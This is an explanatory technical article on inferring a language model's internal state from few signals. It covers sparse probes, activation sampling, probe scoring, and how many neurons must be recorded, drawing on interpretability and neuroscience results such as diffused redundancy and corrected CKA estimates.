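# Sparse probing and activation sampling as ways to infer a model's internal state

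## What it means to read a model's state from a few signals

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations, which together make up its internal state for that input. A language model with 6.9 billion parameters computes more than half a million activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in just one type of layer. Sparse probing and activation sampling use only a small part of these activations. Activation sampling means recording only some units, layers, tokens or inputs. Sparse probing means training a small classifier on a handful of activations to predict some property of the input, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement. Researchers who use either method assume that the omitted activations either do not matter or can be inferred from the ones they have, and how safe that assumption is depends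 on what they want to know.

### Neurons, features and probes

Most of the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on each token separately. They multiply the normalised stream by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, multiply by a second matrix, and add the result to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

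Pythia 70M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, has about 12,000 such neurons. One of them, neuron 669 in layer 3, responds to German text. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) discovered a family of neurons like this one, which track the language or type of a whole passage. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed the German neuron through the model's training.

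"Is German" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. The German neuron is close to the ideal of one neuron per feature, but many neurons aren't, particularly in early layers. One neuron in layer 1 of the same model is polysemantic, meaning that it fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". The usual explanation is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than d features must let their directions overlap. A reading along one direction then includes a little of the others, but this interference is tolerable as long as most features are absent from most inputs. Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which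 two features are stored along perpendicular directions and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the directions don't overlap and no information is lost.

Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h, computes a much longer code z = σ(Uh + b), where σ is a nonlinear function, and rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Dz + c. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most entries of z at zero for any given input. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the corresponding column of D is the direction it contributes to ĥ. Ideally, one latent stands for German and another for "prime factors", but the training does not guarantee this.

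A probe instead starts from a property that somebody has already named. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold. A k-sparse probe gives nonzero weight to at most k neurons or latents, so with k = 1, a probe for German text is a threshold on a single neuron or latent.

Alain and Bengio (2016) named linear classifier probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted probes to every layer of image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces similar work on language back to 2015, and neuroscientists had used linear decoders on recorded brain activity well before that.

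### Scoring a probe

To test the German neuron, Quirke and colleagues collected 10,000 of its activations on German text and 10,000 on English, fitted a cutoff on 16,000 of these and scored it on the remaining 4,000. Such a test has true positives (TP, German flagged as German), false positives (FP, English flagged as German) and false negatives (FN, German missed). The standard scores are

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

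recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The German neuron reached an F1 of 0.97. F1 combines precision and recall, which are also informative separately. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several things, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as German nouns.

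F1 depends on the cutoff and on how common the property is in the test set. Suppose a cutoff on one neuron's activation catches 97% of German tokens and wrongly flags 3% of English ones. If the test set is half German and half English, F1 is 0.97. If it is 1% German, the same cutoff has a precision of about 0.25 and an F1 of about 0.39, because it wrongly flags about three English tokens for every German token it catches.

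The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, avoids both dependencies. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used it to compare probes across 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. However, a user cannot work out from a high AUC alone how many false alarms to expect.

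### Why record only part of the state

Anyone who has the weights of an open model can record every activation. The most obvious reason to sample instead is storage. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, reports that text takes 2 bytes per token and activations take 8K bytes, 4,096 times as much. Its developers therefore generated activations as training needed them and saved none. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar set for Google's Gemma 2 models, used stored activations. For 8 billion tokens, these took about 100 TiB for one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, and about 17 PiB for all sites and layers of that model and the 2-billion-parameter model. Storing them still took fewer resources than running the model again for every autoencoder. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes for the successor, Gemma Scope 2.

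One linear probe on a live model adds little computation, so saving compute is a weak reason to read only a few signals in that case. A probe on a 4,096-entry vector needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs roughly 8 billion. Compute and memory become a concern with many probes, many layers or very wide layers. Alain and Bengio ran into this problem with Inception v3, an image classifier whose first layers output a few million numbers per image. One probe on such a layer could take up gigabytes, more than the entire model. One of their remedies was to pick a random subset of the features and use the same subset every time. They also wanted fewer inputs because a probe with millions of weights can memorise its training labels.

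Sparse probes are also easier to interpret, because a person can look up what each of 16 latents responds to. Nobody can do that for the thousands of weights in a dense probe, which may be adding up weak correlates of the property from across the layer. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 latents when they wanted to interpret the probes and 128 when they wanted performance, since more latents gave better scores.

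### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A researcher who gets a good result from a few signals may be claiming any of three things. The first is that the signals predict a labelled property of the input, as when neuron 669 separates German from English. The second is that they predict the other activations, so the unrecorded part of the state can be recovered from the recorded part. The third and strongest is that they show what the model uses in its computation, so changing the signals would change its output.

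You can predict a label accurately from a few activations and still know very little about the others. For example, if another neuron's average activation differs between German and English by one within-language standard deviation, language explains only a fifth of that neuron's variance on a balanced sample. Conversely, a near-perfect reconstruction of the state can completely miss a property that appears on one token in a thousand, because that property contributes so little to the total variance. Monitors are often meant to detect such rare properties.

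### Predicting the activations nobody measured

The claim about other activations has a standard mathematical form. Split the units into a measured set S and an unmeasured set U, and subtract from every activation its average, so that the data are centred. Write Σ_SS for the matrix of covariances among the measured units and Σ_US for the covariances between unmeasured and measured ones. The aim is the matrix B that makes the average squared error of the prediction Bx_S as small as possible. At the minimum, the errors have no remaining correlation with anything in S, which gives BΣ_SS = Σ_US. Solving for B gives the best linear prediction:

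x̂_U = Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ x_S

Estimating the covariances requires recording both sets together once, on a sample of inputs. After that, the measured set is enough as long as the covariances stay the same.

The usual score is explained variance, or R². For one unmeasured activation x with prediction x̂,

R² = 1 − E[(x − x̂)²] / Var(x)

where E is the average over inputs. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

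The smallest case has two neurons, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Here Σ_SS is 1 and Σ_US is 0.8, so the best guess for the unmeasured neuron is 0.8 times the measured one. The remaining error has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so R² = 0.64. With one predictor, the best linear R² is always the squared correlation. Even with a correlation as high as 0.8, the typical error is 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1 when nothing is measured.

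With more than one measured neuron, the inverse Σ_SS⁻¹ discounts whatever the measured neurons have in common. If a second measured neuron also correlates at 0.8 with the target, R² rises from 0.64 to only 0.67 when the two measured neurons correlate at 0.9 with each other, but to 0.98 when they correlate at 0.3. A good set of signals therefore consists of neurons that each add predictive information, and these are not necessarily the neurons that predict best individually.

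A low score for linear prediction does not show that the information is missing. Shi and colleagues give an example with two independent features, each either 0 or 1, stored in a single number as their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear prediction of either feature from h has an R² of one half, however rare the features are. A nonlinear decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, that decoder's R² is about 0.99. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, generalises this method.

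### What the model uses

A probe or reconstruction can be accurate even if the model does not rely on the signals. Two neurons can correlate at 0.8 because both respond to German, even if neither influences the other. A probe can also work well on an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing images through layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about features. Causal use is on the fifth level, and establishing it requires an intervention.

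The standard intervention is ablation, in which the researcher sets a neuron to zero or to its average and measures what the model does worse. Quirke and colleagues fixed neuron 669 at its average value on English text, and the fully trained model's loss on German, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by more than 10%. They found that the loss rose because the neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens and enables neurons in later layers that complete common German word sequences.

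So in the finished model, German can be decoded from this neuron, and the model also uses it. Earlier in training, the neuron detected German before the model made much use of it. It had an F1 of 0.9 by the thirteenth saved checkpoint, but ablating it at the twentieth still raised the German loss by only 0.4%. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. Someone who picked one of these German neurons by its score alone would probably have picked one the model didn't need.

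Newer work finds the same gap in larger models, though the results are less clear-cut. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked sparse-autoencoder latents by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depends on them. The two top-100 lists had 12 latents in common. Removing shared latents flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that were only on the probe-alignment list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Some of this difference is expected, because the shared latents were selected partly for their effect on the output. The difference also shrinks, to 12% against 8.5%, when the rankings use one half of the data and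 the test uses the other. Even so, alignment with a good probe is a poor guide to which latents affect the output.

For language neurons, the evidence since the Pythia studies is mixed. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared choosing neurons in LLaMA2-7B by how often they are active on a language with choosing them by how much they contribute to the output, which they estimated by tracing the output score back through the network. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons chosen by activity barely changed accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test (37% before, 38% after). Silencing those chosen by contribution lowered it to 22%, but also lowered the model's score on an English test by ten points. For Chinese, silencing the neurons chosen by contribution did less damage than silencing random neurons. The results show that frequent activity is not the same as importance, but are much weaker evidence that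 the contribution method isolates one language.

Some of the gap may also come from crude statistics. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares a neuron's full range of activations across languages instead of counting how often it is positive, and reports up to 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron. Choosing neurons by correlation can therefore work much better than its simplest version suggests, though showing this still required an intervention.

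Even a neuron that passes the ablation test may account for only a small part of what the model does with a feature. When Gurnee and colleagues silenced one French neuron in Pythia 70M, the loss on French text rose by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has some 524,000 neurons, silencing a French neuron raised the loss by 0.2%.

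## How many signals must be measured

The number of signals a researcher needs to measure depends mainly on how complex the activity is, and only weakly on how many neurons the network has. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, but its activity on some set of inputs is always a mixture of the same three patterns. The strengths of those patterns then describe the activity of the whole layer. A researcher who already knows how each pattern affects each neuron can find the three strengths by measuring three neurons, because each reading gives one equation and three independent equations determine three unknowns. Three neurons would still be enough if the layer had 10 million.

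Real activity is less tidy because it curves, contains noise, and may involve different patterns for different inputs. Much of the theory for these harder cases comes from neuroscience, where nobody can record the whole system. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) estimated that, at the historical rate of improvement, recording every neuron in a typical mammalian circuit for complex behaviour would not be possible for more than 100 years. Recordings of hundreds of neurons tended to vary along far fewer directions than there were neurons, and Gao and Ganguli asked whether recording more neurons would change that.

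### Task complexity

The main example is a monkey reaching in different directions. After averaging over repeated reaches, the state of the recorded neurons depends only on the angle of the reach and the time since it began. As these vary, the state traces out a curved two-dimensional surface in a space with one axis per neuron. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and its dimension K is 2 here. K can be much smaller than the number of perpendicular directions the activity occupies. For instance, a curve has K = 1 but can wind through hundreds of perpendicular directions.

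How much a manifold can wind depends on how quickly activity changes. If the neurons respond almost identically to two neighbouring angles, the surface can bend only slightly between them. Gao and Ganguli define neuronal task complexity (NTC) as the volume of the range of task parameters, measured in units of the distance over which activity stays correlated. For parameters with ranges L₁, …, L_K and correlation lengths λ₁, …, λ_K, this is roughly the product of the ratios Lᵢ/λᵢ. If the angles and the duration of the reach each span ten correlation lengths, the NTC is about 100. The NTC roughly counts the distinct activity patterns that could appear in the experiment. The data cannot have more dimensions than this, however many neurons the researcher records.

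Gao and Ganguli's second result gives the number of neurons M needed to preserve the shape of the manifold:

M ≥ (1/ε) K log(NTC)

Here ε is the fractional error the researcher will accept in the distances between states, and the logarithm is natural. With K = 2, NTC = 100 and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 5 × 2 × 4.6, or about 46 neurons, however many there are in total. A task a hundred times as complex, with an NTC of 10,000, would only double the requirement to 92. In recordings from monkey motor cortex, Gao and Ganguli confirmed that the required number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the NTC.

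The formula omits constants, though, so 46 is not a number to plan an experiment around. Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, looked for the constants by simulation. They generated random smooth manifolds, projected them onto randomly chosen subspaces, and recorded the worst error in any distance. The number of dimensions that kept this error below ε in 95% of projections was approximately

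M ≈ (1.2 ln V + 2.5K) / ε²

where V is essentially the NTC. The same example now needs about 263 measurements, nearly six times as many, mostly because the formula divides by ε² instead of ε. The upper bound that Lahiri and colleagues could derive mathematically was about 100 times higher than their simulations, and an earlier bound was more than 100 times higher again. The mathematics is therefore a good guide to how the requirement grows and a poor guide to its size.

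The probability that a projection onto M random dimensions changes a given distance by more than a fraction ε is at most about 2e^(−Mε²/4). The logarithm arises because this probability falls exponentially with M. For the same overall risk of a bad projection, each doubling of the number of distances to preserve adds only a fixed number of measurements to the bound, about 70 at ε = 0.2.

### Noisy readings

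Averaging over repeated reaches removes most of the noise. For single trials, Gao and Ganguli studied a simpler geometry in which the responses to P stimuli lie near a flat K-dimensional subspace and each recorded neuron has a signal-to-noise ratio SNR. A researcher can estimate K and decode the stimuli accurately if, roughly,

M > K, P > K and SNR·√(MP) > K

The first two conditions apply the equation-counting argument to neurons and to stimuli. Under the third, more stimuli can make up for fewer neurons, and vice versa. With K = 20 and an SNR of 0.1, the number of neurons times the number of stimuli (MP) must exceed 40,000, so 200 neurons with 200 stimuli or 100 neurons with 400 stimuli would be on the borderline. The change from failure to success is abrupt, so a sample slightly too small can fail badly.

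These simple conditions underestimate the number of neurons and stimuli needed near the limit. Gao and Ganguli also give a fuller condition and simulate it for 5,000 neurons with K = 20 and an SNR of 5. In that case, 21 neurons and 21 stimuli would meet the simple conditions, but the fuller one requires about 75 of each.

A language model has almost no trial noise, because the same text produces practically the same activations every time. But activity unrelated to the patterns a researcher cares about can act like noise, and there may be a lot of it.

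### Recovering sparse activity

A model might represent thousands of features while any one token involves only a few dozen. Over a whole dataset, its activity then occupies a great many directions, and a bound based on K asks for a great many neurons. Compressed sensing uses the fact that few features are active at once. If a vector has n entries and at most k of them are nonzero, a decoder can recover it from a number of random measurements on the order of

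k · log(n/k)

Each measurement is a weighted sum of all n entries, with random weights that the decoder knows. The number of measurements needed is about k × ln(n/k), multiplied by a constant that depends on the method and the accuracy required. For n = 16,384 possible features and k = 50 active ones, k × ln(n/k) is 50 × ln(328), or about 290.

Fifty measurements would be enough if the positions of the 50 active entries were already known. The additional measurements are needed to find those positions. Lahiri and colleagues describe the vectors with k active entries as a collection of flat k-dimensional subspaces, one for each choice of active positions. The logarithm of the number of choices is roughly k·log(n/k) + k, and the number of random projections needed grows only in proportion to that logarithm. Once the measurements preserve distances between sparse vectors, two different sparse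 vectors cannot produce the same readings. The decoder can then search for the sparsest vector that fits, usually by minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

### Why neurons are imperfect measurements

A researcher who samples activations records individual neurons rather than random weighted sums of all the neurons in the layer. Lahiri and colleagues say only that recording a subset of neurons "could potentially be modeled as a random projection". Whether the model fits depends on how the activity is oriented and how sparse and noisy it is.

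Gao and Ganguli's bound requires the manifold to be oriented randomly enough relative to the neurons that each neuron carries a little of every pattern. The worst case is activity that is sparse in the neurons. If 50 of 16,384 neurons are active and a researcher records 290 at random, the sample contains 0.9 active neurons on average, and about 41% of the time it contains none. Random sampling should work much better if the 50 active things are features that each spread over many neurons. Superposition helps in this case because it makes each neuron a weighted sum of features, much like a random measurement. Decoding still requires the weights, which for a language model means first learning the feature directions from full recordings.

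Most networks are probably somewhere in between. A random tenth of the neurons in Pythia 70M would miss the German neuron nine times out of ten. Other neurons in that model also tracked German, so the sample might still detect the language, but the theory does not guarantee detection of a feature represented by a single neuron.

Sparsity can also fail because the inactive entries are small instead of zero. Suppose that the 50 active entries in the earlier example have size 1 and the other 16,334 have size 0.05. Together, the small entries contribute about 41 units of variance to a random measurement, compared with 50 from the active ones. A vector that looks sparse on a plot can therefore be far from sparse for recovery purposes. Decoding is even harder when features tend to occur together.

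Noise is a problem when measuring single neurons because some may respond strongly to the patterns of interest while others are nearly silent or respond to something else. An unlucky sample of neurons has a lower signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) than the layer as a whole and needs more neurons or more inputs to compensate. A random weighted sum instead mixes strong and weak neurons, so every measurement has a similar SNR.

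### Are language model activations sparse?

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) tested the sparsity assumption on small models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2 families. It used sparse coding, which, like a sparse autoencoder, reconstructs activation vectors from a learned dictionary, but searches for the non-negative coefficients directly. The search minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients.

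To measure sparsity, Deng and colleagues divided the final loss by the penalty weight and by the average size of the largest coefficient. They preferred this to counting nonzero coefficients, which overestimated the true number of active features on synthetic data. When the reconstruction is perfect, their measure equals the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest, so coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.5 would count as 2.5 features. On synthetic data, it matched the true number well up to about 20, then levelled off.

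By this measure, the models' token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) were much sparser than random Gaussian vectors. Larger embeddings had more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the embedding size. Deng and colleagues then ran four BERT models on Wikipedia abstracts and found sparse activations in every layer. The embeddings were generally the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers were sparser again.

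This is reasonable evidence that the activations are more structured than Gaussian noise, though that is a weak claim. The measure may also become unreliable under strong superposition, when there are many more features than dimensions, because sums of so many directions start to look Gaussian. The models are also small and old. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, but the training forces the code to be sparse, so a sparse code is weak evidence that the activations were sparse. The reconstruction error is more informative.

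### Measuring similarity and dimension

To apply any of these results, a researcher needs to know how complex the activity is, which is commonly measured by effective dimension, and whether a sample has preserved its structure, which is commonly measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both measures give misleading values when the sample is small.

Effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, starts from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its perpendicular principal directions:

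γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Ten equal eigenvalues give γ = 10, while eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. Tiny eigenvalues hardly affect γ, so it is more useful than a count of all directions with any variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that the γ largest directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance, citing *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017).

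The rule fails when the eigenvalues have a long tail. If they fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over 10,000 directions, γ is 58, but the top 58 directions explain just 47% of the variance. Long tails occur in brains. A talk abstract, World Wide's *Information Capacity*, describes recordings from awake mice in which the activity of 20,000 neurons was high-dimensional and its eigenvalues followed a power law.

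CKA compares two sets of activations on the same inputs. Let X and Y be matrices with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. XXᵀ is then a table of how similar every pair of inputs is according to the first set of neurons, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second set. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √( tr((XXᵀ)²) · tr((YYᵀ)²) )

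A score of 1 means that both sets arrange the inputs the same way, up to rotation and overall scale. The two sets can contain different neurons, and even different numbers of neurons.

### How small samples distort both measures

The plain CKA formula gives scores that are too high when there are too few inputs. Two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, score about 0.91. Researchers often remove this error by leaving out comparisons of an input with itself.

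Too few neurons have the opposite effect, and that correction does not help. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derived an approximate formula for the remaining error. If the two representations have effective dimensions γₐ and γ_b, and the researcher samples Qₐ and Q_b neurons from them, then

measured CKA ≈ true CKA / √( (1 + (γₐ − 1)/Qₐ) · (1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b) )

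The error comes from the denominator of CKA, which compares each sample of neurons with itself. Pairing each neuron with itself inflates the denominator but not the numerator, which compares different neurons. For two identical representations of effective dimension 300, each sampled at 200 neurons, the formula gives 1/2.495, or about 0.40 instead of 1. At 2,000 neurons it gives 0.87. Someone who saw a score of 0.40 would probably conclude that the representations were quite different.

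Effective dimension also comes out too low. For P inputs and Q neurons, Chun and colleagues found that

1/γ_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

so the measured value is always below the smallest of the three numbers on the right. The table applies both formulas to a true effective dimension of 300, assuming unlimited inputs.

| Neurons sampled | CKA of two identical representations | Measured effective dimension |
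|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 43 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 120 |
| 500 | 0.63 | 188 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 261 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 291 |

Underestimating the dimension is dangerous because it makes a small sample look adequate. A researcher with 200 neurons would measure a dimension of 120 and conclude that there were more neurons than dimensions, as Gao and Ganguli's conditions require. The true dimension is 300, so 200 neurons are too few.

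### Correcting the estimates

Chun and colleagues correct CKA and effective dimension in the same way. Both formulas contain averages over products of activations. When the same neuron or input appears twice in a product, the factors are correlated by construction, which causes the error. The corrected estimators average only over products in which no neuron or input repeats. Some error remains because the final score is a ratio of two estimates, but it is usually much smaller than the error the correction removes.

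The clearest test for CKA used electrodes in the visual cortex of monkeys. Chun and colleagues split the electrodes from one brain region of one animal into separate groups, which should have a CKA of about 1 with each other. The usual estimates were well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the corrected estimate was close to 1 even for small groups. They also used the corrected estimate to compare brains with image networks, but did not apply it to language models.

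Chun and colleagues tested the corrected effective dimension on a Llama 3 base model. They gave the model 483 sentences in each of nine languages, recorded all 4,096 activations at the last token of each sentence, and calculated the dimension from random subsets of the sentences. The ordinary estimate fell sharply as the subsets shrank, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate could not have exceeded about 48, whatever the true value. It still showed dimension rising towards the middle of the network and then falling, but it hid finer differences between layers.

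This test kept every neuron, so it supports the correction for missing inputs but provides little evidence about the correction for missing neurons. Evidence for the correction for missing neurons comes from synthetic data and brain recordings, where the corrected estimate also changed little as the number of neurons fell. Anyone with access to the weights can record every neuron once, on a moderate number of inputs, and correct only for the missing inputs.

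No correction can account for kinds of input that the researcher never sampled. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) shows how limited sampling can affect the dimension measured in brain recordings. Activity in the cortex often stays correlated for about 100 milliseconds, so a reach lasting about a second provides only about ten independent samples. Once Zhao and colleagues included this limit in their calculations, a network with random connections had about the same dimension as recordings from monkey motor cortex. The low dimension of the recordings may therefore reflect their length more than the organisation of the brain. Thousands of tokens from one long document could be similarly misleading, because neighbouring tokens share a topic, style and language. A dimension measured on German news articles is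 a poor basis for deciding how many neurons to record when the model writes code.

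## What a random sample of neurons preserves

A researcher who has recorded a whole layer can test how many of its neurons a linear probe needs, without relying on theory. The researcher draws k neurons at random, fits a new probe on those alone, and scores it on held-out examples, then repeats this with several other draws of the same size and with other values of k. The average score for each k shows how much a sample of that size preserves, and the spread between draws shows how much the result depends on which neurons were drawn.

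The random neurons' score can be compared with the scores of two other probes, one that uses the full layer and one that uses the layer's first k principal components (the k perpendicular directions that carry the most variance). If the random neurons do as well as the principal components but both fall well short of the full layer, the problem is probably the size of the sample rather than which neurons were drawn.

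### Diffused redundancy

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 30 image models in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They found that almost any random sample above a certain size did nearly as well as the whole layer. They named this diffused redundancy, meaning that different parts of the layer carry the same information and are spread throughout it, so there is no need to search for them.

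For a layer with n neurons, their measure is

DR = 1 − f/n

where f is the smallest sample size that keeps, on average over draws, at least a fraction δ of the full layer's accuracy. A layer of 2,048 neurons that needs 205 of them has a DR of 0.9. A layer has far too many subsets to try them all, so Nanda and colleagues tried a limited number of sizes, with five random draws for each.

The table gives the paper's results for δ = 0.9 in six models trained on ImageNet-1k (photographs in 1,000 categories). The probes used the layer just before the output to classify images from four other datasets: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 categories), Flowers (102 kinds) and Pets (37 breeds). Each entry gives the approximate number of neurons needed and, in brackets, the share that a researcher could drop.

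| Model | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 (70%) | 192 (50%) | 192 (50%) | 77 (80%) |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 115 (70%) | 192 (50%) | 192 (50%) | 115 (70%) |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 (80%) | 256 (50%) | 256 (50%) | 51 (90%) |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 (90%) | 1,024 (50%) | 1,638 (20%) | 205 (90%) |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 (95%) | 410 (80%) | 1,024 (50%) | 102 (95%) |
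| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 (95%) | 819 (80%) | 819 (80%) | 205 (95%) |

In ResNet50, 90% of the neurons were dispensable for CIFAR10 but only 20% for Flowers. The network and layer were the same, so how redundant a layer is depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pets has 37 classes and needed no more neurons than CIFAR10 in any of the six models. The many dog breeds in ImageNet may have helped with Pets.

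The CIFAR10 column fits the idea that the number of neurons needed depends on the complexity of the activity rather than the size of the layer. The number stays between 102 and 205, while the layers range from 384 to 4,096 neurons. The Flowers column fits less well, since the number ranges from 192 to 1,638 and is higher for the wide layers. Some of this variation may come from the coarse choice of sample sizes, and some from the target, which is higher for a model whose full layer does better.

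Keeping 90% of the accuracy is also a lenient standard. If the full layer is right 95% of the time, a sample that meets this standard may be right only 85.5% of the time, which nearly triples the errors. For CIFAR10, ResNet50 needed 20% of its neurons, twice as many, to get within 5% of the full layer's accuracy.

### Why almost any sample works

The scores varied little between random samples of neurons, which is evidence that the information is spread redundantly across many neurons. If only a few neurons had carried it, the scores would have varied more, because some samples would have included those neurons and others would have missed them.

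A sample has to be large enough to be likely to include at least one neuron that carries the feature. If c neurons are interchangeable sources of the same feature and a researcher samples 10% of the layer, the chance of including at least one of them is about 1 − 0.9ᶜ. That is 10% for one neuron, 88% for 20 and 99.5% for 50. A narrow layer cannot hold that many copies, and in a version of ResNet50 trained with only eight neurons in this layer, probes needed nearly all eight.

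Redundancy also depends on how a model is trained. Nanda and colleagues found more of it in models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, and in models trained on images altered to fool them. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made almost no difference at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8. This is surprising because dropout should push a network to spread its information across neurons.

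Random samples of neurons did worse than the same number of principal components up to about 20% of the layer. Larger samples did about equally well, so they seem to capture roughly as much of the useful variance.

Random neurons also clearly beat random projections, in which each reading is a randomly weighted sum of the whole layer. The theory of sampling treats recorded neurons as an imperfect substitute for such sums, so one might have expected the reverse. Nanda and colleagues conclude that keeping to the directions the network has learned helps. Plausibly, training makes individual neurons useful to the linear output layer that takes them as input, and a random sum mixes those useful readings with irrelevant ones. If the layer consisted of noisy copies of a few features, both methods should do about equally well once readings clearly outnumbered features, so copying alone wouldn't explain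 the gap. The probes may also have contributed, because Nanda and colleagues trained them all with the same fixed settings, which may have suited raw neurons better than weighted sums.

### Why CKA was stable and accuracy was not

Nanda and colleagues also compared samples with the full layer using CKA, the similarity score for two sets of activations. In a ResNet50 trained on altered images, a random 10% of the neurons scored above 0.9. The CKA curves looked much the same for all four image datasets, although the number of neurons the probes needed differed greatly between datasets.

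CKA does not use the labels, so it cannot measure which differences between images matter for a task. It also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, because the variances enter the formula squared. Suppose a layer has two directions, with variances of 10 and 1, and a sample captures the first perfectly and misses the second completely. The sample loses 9% of the variance, but its CKA with the full layer is 100/√(101 × 100), or 0.995. If only the missing direction separates two similar flowers, a probe on the sample can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

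### Some classes lose more than others

As Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, the loss of accuracy fell mostly on a few classes. They measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics that is 0 when all classes score the same. It rose as accuracy fell, in every model and on every dataset. With the smallest samples, the probes gave nearly the same answer for every image. A probe that keeps 90% of its average accuracy on ten equally common classes could have lost one class entirely, so anyone who tests a sample should look at the score for each class.

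Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, trained a decoder to reconstruct small images of clothing from a classifier's last convolutional layer. They also trained decoders on only some of the layer's neurons. Each subset was a run of consecutive neurons, which is as good as a random choice because the order of neurons in a layer has no meaning.

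With 2% of the neurons, some garments came out as recognisable but generic examples of their class, without the details the full layer preserved. Others became faint overlays of several classes, such as a sneaker on top of a pair of trousers. Schneider and Vlachos say this happens when none of the sampled neurons is strongly related to the garment's class. With a single neuron, a viewer could only guess the class.

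These results are example pictures rather than measured errors, and they are easy to overrate. The decoder learned during training what a typical shoe looks like, so it can draw a convincing shoe once the neurons indicate "shoe", and most of the detail comes from the decoder.

### Random chunks of wide layers

A stricter test keeps the network's original output weights instead of fitting a new probe. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, set all but a random chunk of the last hidden layer to zero and measured the network's own test error. They used 500 random chunks of each size. Above a critical size, the error for a chunk of w neurons followed

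error(w) ≈ error_∞ + c/√w

where c is a constant and error_∞ is the error of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks. Four times as many neurons halve the excess error, so a chunk of 100 neurons that is 4 percentage points above the limit should come down to 2 points with 400. Averages of independent measurements improve at the same rate. Doimo and colleagues therefore interpret a large chunk as a set of independent, noisy estimates of the same features, and call it a clone of the full layer.

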